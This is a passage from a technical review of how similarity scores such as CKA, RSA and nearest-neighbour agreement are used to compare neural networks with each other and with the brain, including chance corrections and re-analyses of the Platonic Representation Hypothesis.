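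*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) argues that ordinary stitching doesn't account for the information each network ignores. The researchers trained the connecting layer on images that the first network represents almost identically to the original photographs, then tested the combined network on ordinary images. With ResNet-18 classifiers, this revealed differences between networks that use different cues, which standard stitching had missed. It also suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial changes are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had found.

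*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* examines how responses are organised within a population of units and finds differences that standard similarity scores do not capture. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) relies on a similarity score to study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. It uses high CKA as evidence that different circuits extracted from language models do not reflect separate, specialised mechanisms. The median CKA between the extracted circuits and the full models was at least 0.93, and at least 0.98 for models with up to a billion parameters.

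CKA alone supports this conclusion only weakly. Each circuit is part of the model it is compared with, so the two share weights as well as inputs. As the earlier results on outliers and small components showed, a circuit could also preserve a few large components while losing information that matters for a task. Comparing the full model with random subsets of the same size would show how much of the 0.93 depends on having found the right circuit.

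## Does the reported convergence of larger models survive correction for chance similarity?

The most ambitious convergence claim covers models that take different kinds of input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models that learn more tasks supposedly recover more of the reality that produced them.

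Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which images and text each record every event without loss. In that world, certain learners arrive at a kernel matrix whose entries measure how much more often two events occur close together than by chance. Since images and text record the same events, image and text models of this kind arrive at the same matrix, up to a constant. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover such cases.

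### The evidence for the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues mainly used the nearest-neighbour score, with ten neighbours per input. They divided the number of shared neighbours by ten, so a score of 1 means identical neighbour lists. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the 19 other visual tasks also had more similar representations.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model processed each picture and the language model processed its caption, so each row of one activation matrix corresponded to a row of the other. After clamping and rescaling the activations as described earlier, the paper computed the score for each pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest. Language models that predicted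 text better also had higher similarity scores with vision models.

The highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They had tried CKA first, but it showed only a "very weak trend", even among models of one type. They consider CKA too strict because it also counts the similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

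### Why wide layers look alike

Ordinary CKA is biased upward when layers are wide and inputs are few, and a short calculation gives the size of the bias. Suppose two unrelated layers have $d$ units each, and their activations for $n$ inputs are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of a layer's kernel matrix is the squared length of one input's activation vector, which is about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ independent products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it averages 0 and its square averages $d$.

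The numerator of linear CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. The $n$ diagonal products are all about $d^2$, while the off-diagonal products have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum is about $nd^2$. In the denominator, the squared entries of each matrix add up to about $nd^2$ on the diagonal and $n^2d$ off it. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

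With 1,000 inputs, the chance score is 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096 units. If the layers have different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n}\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_2+n}}$$

For 1,024 inputs and a vision model with 768 units, this gives a score of 0.57 for a language model with 3,200 units and 0.62 for one with 8,192. The larger language model would get a higher similarity score with the vision model even if neither had learned anything.

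Width also inflates real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that for a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA can approach 1 as layers get wider even if the layers share only part of their signal. If $c$ is the score with unlimited inputs, the algebra above gives a measured score of about

$$\frac{d+nc}{d+n}$$

With 1,000 inputs, a true score of 0.25 appears as 0.63 for layers of 1,000 units and as 0.85 for layers of 4,096.

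Real units are correlated and vary by different amounts, so the participation ratio replaces $d$. A layer with a participation ratio of 25 has a chance score of only 0.02 with 1,000 inputs, however many units it has. Greater width raises the chance score only if it adds effective dimensions, which it often seems to do in practice. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare image models from the same family that differed only in width. The score that chance alone could reach rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

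The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level, which does not depend on width. If two lists of $k$ neighbours from a set of $n$ inputs are unrelated, each input on one list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being on the other, which is also the expected score. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs it is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is far above chance.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

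Depth can also raise scores, because researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 80 have 960 possible layer pairs, and if a study reports the highest score among them, that score is partly due to chance. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent comparisons than layer pairs.

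In the random example, searching over more layer pairs raises the score much less than width does. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, a single CKA score varies by less than 0.001 around its average of 0.5, so even the best of 1,000 independent pairs stays below 0.51. In real models, however, layers differ in their effective number of dimensions, so the search tends to pick pairs that would score high by chance. The deeper of two models is often also the wider one, so both effects can raise its score.

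### Two ways to correct for chance

The derivation shows that CKA's chance score comes from the diagonal of the kernel matrices, where every product is positive. This is why debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. If $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ are the two uncentred kernel matrices with zeros on the diagonal and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the numerator becomes

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

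The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two account for centring. The denominator uses the same formula to compare each matrix with itself. Unrelated layers then score close to 0, sometimes slightly below it.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 720 images, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity for 1,854 images. When they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the responses in their original order, it was slightly positive for the scans but still zero for the magnetic recordings, so the apparent match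 with those recordings did not depend on the images.

Debiasing needs a new derivation for each score, and not every estimator removes the effect of width. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, a variant from 2025 that corrects for dependence between units stayed near its maximum at every width when the layers shared some signal. Their own method, permutation calibration, works with any score that has a known maximum:

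1. Compute the score for the correct pairing of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. If the models were unrelated, the real score would exceed $\tau$ at most 5 per cent of the time.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

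$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling changes only the order of the rows in one activation matrix, so the shuffled scores reflect the width, participation ratio and outliers of the real layers, without any assumption about how activations are distributed. In the random example, $\tau$ is close to $d/(d+n)$, and the formula corrects the inflated score of 0.85 to the true 0.25. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 barely changes, because its threshold is only slightly above 0.01.

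If a study reports the best pair of layers, the shuffled data must go through the same search. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to every layer of the language model, compute the scores for all pairs of layers, and keep the highest. They repeat this 200 times and compare the real maximum with the 200 shuffled ones. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best is not enough, because in their simulations the result still rose with depth.

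The method assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. That assumption doesn't hold if a dataset contains, for example, ten frames from each video, so the shuffles have to preserve those groups.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with the same 1,024 pictures and captions. They paired each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability to predict text. They computed Procrustes similarity for only 48 of the pairs because it takes longer.

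| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction for chance similarity, the convergence measured by global scores, which use all the inputs together, largely disappears, but agreement on nearest neighbours still grows with the language model's ability. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. They found a similar pattern for videos and text, although neighbour agreement clearly grew for only the two largest of the four video models.

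Calibration removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The loss of growth is uncertain for linear CKA because the pairs involve just 12 language models. With 12 independent observations, a correlation below about 0.58 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a correlation of 0.45 could reflect a weaker trend or none.

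Calibration lowered the correlation for debiased CKA from 0.65 to about zero, which is puzzling because debiasing already removes the effect of width. The search across layers is then the main thing left to correct, but its effect is tiny in the random example. The simplest effects of width and depth may therefore not explain the whole drop.

The re-analysis also weakens the original argument less than it might appear from the table. Huh and colleagues chose the nearest-neighbour score because they had found little evidence of convergence with CKA, and the nearest-neighbour evidence held up after the correction.

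### Do models agree on local distances?

Two models could agree on which pictures are neighbours but disagree on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on these local distances, using CKA with a narrow RBF kernel. With a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but most calibrated scores were about zero. They concluded that models do not converge on local distances.

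The kernel was probably too narrow to support that conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that in DINOv2, one of the vision models compared, the average cosine between a Wikipedia picture and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 is 0.80. For unit vectors, this is a distance of 0.63, at which a kernel with $\sigma=0.1$ has a value of about two billionths. The kernel matrix is then almost the identity matrix, as with the narrow kernel in the two-cube experiment, and contains almost no information about distances.

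At $\sigma=0.5$, the kernel value for such a neighbour is about 0.45. With this bandwidth, Gröger and colleagues did find similarity above chance. It rose with model size, then levelled off and declined slightly, so it is still unclear whether models agree on local distances.

### Larger samples and newer models

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue that agreement on such neighbours shows only that models share broad categories. If the collection contains few cars, a vision model and a language model may both match a given car to the same one. With millions of pictures, the vision model may match it to a car in the same pose, and the language model to a caption about the same make.

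They kept the 1,024 pictures but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored roughly between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1 per cent of its size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

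A score of 0.008 means the models share fewer than one in a hundred neighbours, but it is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pictures. It would therefore count as overwhelming evidence of similarity in a test against chance.

The growth in agreement with model ability also depends on what share of the pictures count as neighbours. Among a million pictures, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more on the nearest 1 per cent. The result that held after calibration used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent.

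Newer language models have not continued the original trend in most tests. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to 19 models from the original study and used it to predict how closely 36 newer models would agree with DINOv2. When they measured ability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average agreement. The line did better for two tests close to ordinary language modelling, but only with the nearest-neighbour score. With calibrated CKA and RSA, it failed on all six tests. The study did not scale up the language and vision models together, so the vision models may partly limit agreement, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

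Caption quality also affects the results. Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short, while Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write new ones for the same pictures. As these new captions got longer, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and calibrated RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, with little further gain after about 250 words. Global similarity can therefore be high after calibration if the text is informative. But Gemini wrote the captions after seeing the pictures, so the text may reflect how Gemini organises images.

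For ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but organise the details differently. But when they computed RSA separately among images of the same class, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. The models therefore seem to agree on a good deal of detail within categories, at least when the captions are this long.

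The nearest-neighbour score has its own flaw, since the structure of the dataset can lower it, for example when several pictures match one caption. Increasing the number of generated pictures per caption from one to 12 lowered the score from 0.119 to 0.012, because a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures for the same caption. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66.

Other work supports some form of convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects subtle distinctions in human judgements. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same calibration, including the search across layers, to measures of relational structure and of distance. Its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, suggests a view close to the Aristotelian position.

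*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how representations affect a model's output. For each word, or each class in an image classifier, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that output. After a rotation, the directions from vision models approximately match those from language models. In one experiment, the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image. This changed which object the model reported there.

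Such an intervention provides causal evidence, which a similarity score cannot provide. However, a vision-language model has learned from text as well as images, so the experiment does not compare models with separate kinds of training. Words for objects also name broad categories, and Koepke and colleagues agree that models converge on those.

These disagreements between scores may be consistent with *Contravariance Theory*, even though it suggests that the choice of score matters little for networks that solve hard tasks. Its theorems concern networks that solve the same task with the same inputs, and a vision model given a photograph and a language model given its caption do not meet that condition.

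### What a comparison with shuffled data cannot show

Permutation calibration tests only whether two models are completely unrelated, so any real link between them passes, however narrow. For example, the two otherwise unrelated layers described earlier had a CKA of 0.99 because one of 10,000 inputs was a distant outlier in both. A shuffle almost always moves the outlier to a different row in one layer, so the shuffled scores are close to zero and the calibrated score stays at about 0.99. A high score caused by a group of datapoints that dominates both layers would also survive debiasing.

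A shared component with high variance passes calibration in the same way. In the earlier example with four components, CKA was 0.977 although only the first component matched and the other three were noise. With many inputs, calibration would leave that score almost unchanged.

Koepke and colleagues found a milder version in real models. On the ImageNet photographs, three components accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, but only about 30 per cent of each model's variance. RSA was 0.75 with only these components and 0.55 with all components, while CKA changed by just 0.01. Pairs of models of the same type lost almost no agreement when the researchers added the smaller components, which suggests that those components were not simply noise.

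Calibration also cannot distinguish similarity that models learned from similarity they had before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 between models with random weights. Calibration would count the similarity between the untrained models as real, because shuffling destroys the similarity that comes from their inputs. The paper attributes much of the convergence between language models to their shared architecture and data.

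Trained models may share many learned features and still score lower than untrained ones, because each also develops features of its own. The drop from 0.864 to 0.612 therefore does not show that training makes models less alike in every respect. To separate learned similarity from similarity that existed before training, a study needs untrained networks as a second baseline.

Researchers can also make the shuffle stricter by swapping captions only among pictures of the same category. The shuffled scores then still reflect the models' agreement on categories, so a real score above them must reflect something finer. The same approach could test whether agreement goes beyond other properties, such as caption length or background colour, but only those the researchers have thought to control.

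## Which other published conclusions do these failures weaken?

Many conclusions besides the convergence of image and language models rest on similarity scores. Researchers have used them to argue that two architectures work differently, that forgetting happens in certain layers, and that some models resemble the brain more than others do. How much a flaw in a score weakens such a conclusion depends on the kind of claim and the direction of the error.

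### Matching errors to claims

A misleading score weakens a conclusion when the error favors it, as when a score that is too high supports a claim that networks converge, or one that is too low supports a claim that they differ. An error in the opposite direction makes the claim safer. For instance, if two networks have a high CKA even though different images dominate their first components, their CKA would probably be even higher without those images.

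Many conclusions are comparisons, such as that network A is more similar to B than to C. An error that shifts all scores equally cannot change their order. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore separate the average effect of an analyst's choice from how much that effect varies between systems. In their study of speech, changing which stretches of audio counted as vowels shrank the gap between two kinds of representation in one language from −0.047 to −0.002. Under the choices they tested, the ranking of models was reliable but the ranking of languages was not.

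A score that can be manipulated was not necessarily misleading in a given study. Showing that it was requires evidence that the study's networks had the property that causes the error, or that the result changes after a correction. Nguyen and colleagues provided both kinds of evidence for the block structure.

### Corresponding layers across random starts

Kornblith and colleagues concluded from linear CKA that networks with different random starting weights have corresponding layers, because a layer usually scored highest with the layer at the same depth in another network. Outlier images would make this result harder to obtain. If different images dominated each network, corresponding layers would score low. If the same images dominated every layer of both networks, all pairs would score high and the best match would be close to arbitrary. The finding therefore probably holds for the small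 networks in the 2019 test. It does not extend to large networks with a block structure, because the layers inside the block differed greatly between training runs.

However, untrained networks might pass the same test. The earlier argument about wide random ReLU layers applies at every depth, so two wide untrained networks have nearly the same kernel matrix at any given depth, and that matrix changes with depth. Matching layers show that the networks transform their inputs in a similar sequence, but not that training gave them the same features.

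The 2019 paper also reported that wider networks learn more similar representations, and random weights are a bigger problem for this claim. For two random layers without activation functions, and images whose pixels have a participation ratio of 5, the formula given earlier puts CKA at about 0.73 with 16 units, 0.91 with 64 and 0.99 with 512. Similarity can therefore rise with width before any training. The trend in trained networks may well be real, since theories of infinitely wide networks predict it, but only a comparison with untrained networks of the same widths can show how much of it comes from learning.

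The third conclusion, that early layers learn similar representations from different datasets while later layers do not, is the most vulnerable to these failures. Davari and colleagues found high scores in early layers even when one network was untrained or had memorised random labels. Cui and colleagues restored part of the claim by correcting for the similarity of the inputs. In some of the earlier blocks, the corrected scores separated networks trained on different datasets from random networks.

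### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) used linear CKA to argue that vision transformers and convolutional networks differ strikingly, and in particular that transformers have more uniform representations across their layers.

An early block could produce such a pattern by adding very large values for a few images to the running sum. If later blocks leave those values there, all the later layers will score close to 1 with each other, whatever else changes. Wide ResNets show that this can happen in image classifiers. The running sum alone cannot explain a difference between the architectures, because ResNets also have a running sum.

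Davari and colleagues manipulated a convolutional network to produce a map of uniformly high similarity between layers with little loss of accuracy, so such a map does not require a transformer. But making all the layers dissimilar reduced the vision transformer's accuracy far more than the convolutional network's, which may mean that the transformer depends more on what its layers share.

Neither experiment tests whether outliers caused the original difference. One could test this by recomputing the maps without each layer's dominant images and then without its largest component. If the transformers still had more uniform layers, outliers would not explain the difference.

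*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found architecture less important, but it addressed a different question. It compared 64 vision models, usually at one late layer, and tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The training objective strongly affected this consistency, while architecture and model size did not appear to matter much. Both findings can be true because two networks can reach similar final representations through different sequences of layers.

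### Where forgetting happens

A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh and colleagues used linear CKA to argue that the deeper layers are especially responsible. They compared each layer before and after training on the second task, using a lower score as a sign that the layer had changed more.

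Two errors could exaggerate the contrast between early and late layers. Early layers can score high because they process the same images, even if their learned features have changed. Late layers separate the classes, so training on a new task may move a whole class relative to the others. Davari and colleagues' experiment with a shifted class showed that CKA can then fall close to zero while the classes stay linearly separable, so a low score in a late layer could be mistaken for forgetting.

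If a linear probe (a new linear classifier trained on a layer's outputs) can still recover the first task's classes, the layer has kept that information despite its low CKA. Davari and other colleagues used probes to study forgetting in separate work in 2022. Probes cannot show which weights caused the loss of accuracy, but restoring old weights can. If restoring the old weights in a few late layers recovers performance on the first task and doing the same in early layers does not, the claim about late layers holds whatever the CKA scores are.

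The same paper found that forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar. Doubts about CKA in individual layers matter less for this result, because it concerns how much a network forgets rather than where in the network the forgetting happens, and experiments and a mathematical model both support it.

### Layers at similar depths in language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made a similar claim about layers in different language models. They compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours ranked by cosine similarity. They recorded each layer's activations at the last token of each of 2,048 web texts.

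Layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to agree most on nearest neighbours, so a table of scores for all pairs of layers had high values along its diagonal. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma agreed on six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common.

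Chance agreement cannot explain the scores, because it is only about 0.005 with ten neighbours among 2,048 texts. The massive activations described earlier are also an unlikely cause, because they usually occur at the first token and the study used the last. Outliers can even hide a diagonal, as they did in Yang and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models, where matches emerged once the extreme dimensions were removed. Those matches support Wolfram and Schein's result with a different score, linear CKA, but only for one pair of related models.

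A shared superficial feature is a more serious possibility. Many of the neighbours in the first example ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and activations recorded at the last token are likely to reflect how a text ends. Wolfram and Schein also tested the models on random strings of characters. The diagonal disappeared, but early and late layers again agreed across models, mostly because they grouped strings with the same last few characters.

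If one superficial feature dominated every layer, it would raise all the scores and produce no diagonal. A diagonal would appear only if different features dominated at different depths, in roughly the same order in every model. That would itself be the shared progression that Wolfram and Schein claim, but it would not show that the models process language by the same mechanism.

Their statistical test supports a weaker claim than their plots do. It compares the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere, and the diagonal band widens as the models differ more in depth. For a model with 80 layers and one with 32, the band contains 61 per cent of all layer pairs. The test was significant for every pair of models, even after allowing for the resemblance between neighbouring layers, but for such unequal models it shows only that layers at very different depths match less well.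 The evidence for proportional depth comes from the position of each layer's best match, which was not far from proportional in any pair of models.

The result also depends on the inputs. When one model processed English book passages and another processed German translations, the diagonal was weak. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that tested instruction following. A study that used only web text would have missed this effect of tuning.

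### Which models are most like the brain?

Rankings of models by their similarity to the brain are especially vulnerable because they depend on small differences between scores. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent neural networks with three architectures and three types of activation function to the prefrontal and frontal eye field recordings described earlier. On both datasets, the ranking of the networks depended on which similarity score was used.

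The scores also disagreed on whether the networks did well. Cloos and colleagues made two baselines by scoring altered versions of the neural data against the original. Most networks scored above a baseline on some measures and below it on others. Simple differences in units cannot explain this disagreement, because each score was compared with a baseline on its own scale.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* found that ordinary CKA is biased upward in comparisons with brain recordings. This bias can also change a ranking. Suppose a researcher compares two models with a recording of 100 independent channels for 100 stimuli, and neither model is related to the recording. By the formula for chance similarity, a model layer with 50 independent units has an ordinary CKA of about 0.41 and one with 500 has about 0.65, so the wider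 model ranks first.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes several studies that used different scores and reported opposite trends. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour, scores rise with accuracy on ImageNet and then level off. But one study that used RSA found that more complex models were less similar to human brain activity. These studies also used different data, so the choice of score may not fully explain the opposite trends.

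In 2024, Soni and colleagues tested the measures more directly by applying them to several brain datasets and models. According to a later edition of the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), they found inconsistencies large enough to undermine some conclusions in the field. They also found that researchers often chose a measure because others used it or because it was mathematically elegant, without analysing whether it suited the problem.

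*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to humans or other primates. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. This low agreement makes a single overall ranking hard to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the measures are faulty, since many concern behaviour and others concern different brain areas. The top two models on Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th on neural data. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores gave an order that correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

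#### When the top models tie

A ranking can also fail because the score barely separates the models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. It counted a model as tied with the best one if the model's average score fell within the best model's 95 per cent confidence interval. In most visual regions, several very different models tied for first place.

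With linear predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every region, so the benchmark had little room to distinguish better models. This did not happen with RSA. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes agreement between individuals as the standard a model should meet. Under linear predictivity, models with different architectures and training would often meet it. The standard may also be too lenient if, as Lampinen and colleagues warn, individuals compute the same hard features in different ways.

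Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second test. Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern was very stable across people. If a model layer truly resembles the region, its similarity scores with the other regions should follow the same pattern. Many top-ranked models failed this test, and models that had tied on the ordinary score often differed sharply. A model could pass the ordinary test by representing a feature common to much of the visual system, but that alone would not reproduce one region's particular pattern.

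Other work questions whether high scores identify good models of the brain. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on one of Brain-Score's monkey datasets and concluded that good predictions of brain activation are not a good measure of alignment. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case where the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

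Researchers have proposed different criteria for choosing a score. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures with stricter rules for matching representations were better at separating families of models. This criterion assumes that models resemble others in their family more than they resemble outsiders, which would be false if the families had converged. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) instead tests whether differences in a score correspond to differences in behaviour. This is closer to the purpose of most rankings, but it would penalise a measure for distinguishing between two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

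There is still evidence that models and brains share some organisation. *Contravariance Theory*, which predicts convergence on hard tasks, notes that early, middle and late network layers tend to match early, middle and late areas of the visual system. A bias that raised all the scores equally could not produce this order. The order supports a broad correspondence but does not show which of several high-scoring models is most like the brain.

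### How often do the failures matter in practice?

Davari and colleagues defend earlier work with CKA by arguing that many applications may never involve the harmful transformations. This defence is stronger for some failures than for others. Ordinary training does not optimise for a CKA map shaped like a Christmas tree or for extreme changes that preserve a network's outputs. But it does produce dominant datapoints in wide image classifiers and massive activations in language models, and it often gives easy features more variance than hard ones.

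These failures weaken a result less if it holds across several scores and datasets. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 models on 23 image datasets. Linear CKA, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel and RSA gave highly correlated average similarities. When a pair of models had a very high or very low average similarity, its score varied little between datasets, so an unusual set of images is unlikely to explain it. Pairs in the middle of the range varied more, so a moderate score from a single dataset is weaker evidence.

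Agreement among these three measures is weaker evidence than it seems. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that many popular measures are closely related, and that researchers routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate even though they can be essentially identical. All three measures compare tables of similarity between inputs, so a large component that two models share can raise all three scores on every dataset.

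A better test uses measures that fail for different reasons. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that the dimensions many image networks share are also the most similar to human brain activity. The trend appeared in every network layer, each individual network and each person. It remained when the researchers replaced ridge regression with unregularised regression, and when they matched dimensions one to one without reweighting. They also used simulated data to confirm that their method did not automatically produce a positive relationship between how widely networks share a dimension and how similar it is to brain activity.

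The table lists checks that researchers have used or recommended, and the errors that each can reveal or miss.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the inputs, repeating any search across layers | similarity from width, few inputs or the search | outliers or large components that both networks share | Gröger and colleagues |
| Leave out extreme inputs or dimensions | dominant datapoints and rogue dimensions | small components that differ | Nguyen and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
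| Include untrained networks | similarity due to the inputs or architecture | one easy feature that both networks learned | Khaous and Wisniewski |
| Use a different type of mapping | dependence on one fitting method | features that coincide in the chosen inputs | *Universal dimensions of visual representation* |
| Repeat on other datasets | features that coincide in only one dataset | features that dominate in all of them | *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* |
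| Compare the pattern across layers or brain regions | a shared feature that raises all the scores | different mechanisms with the same pattern | Wolfram and Schein; Höfling and colleagues |
| Fit linear probes | task information that is missing despite a high score or present despite a low one | information the network never uses | Ding and colleagues |
| Stitch the networks together in both directions | task information that only one network has | different cues that lead to the same answers | *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* |

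Stitching tests need to be run in both directions because success in one direction can be trivial. A layer's input can always replace its output if the connecting layer can repeat the original layer's computation. The reverse may be impossible because the original layer may have discarded information. A one-way test could therefore count two representations as equivalent when one contains much more information than the other.
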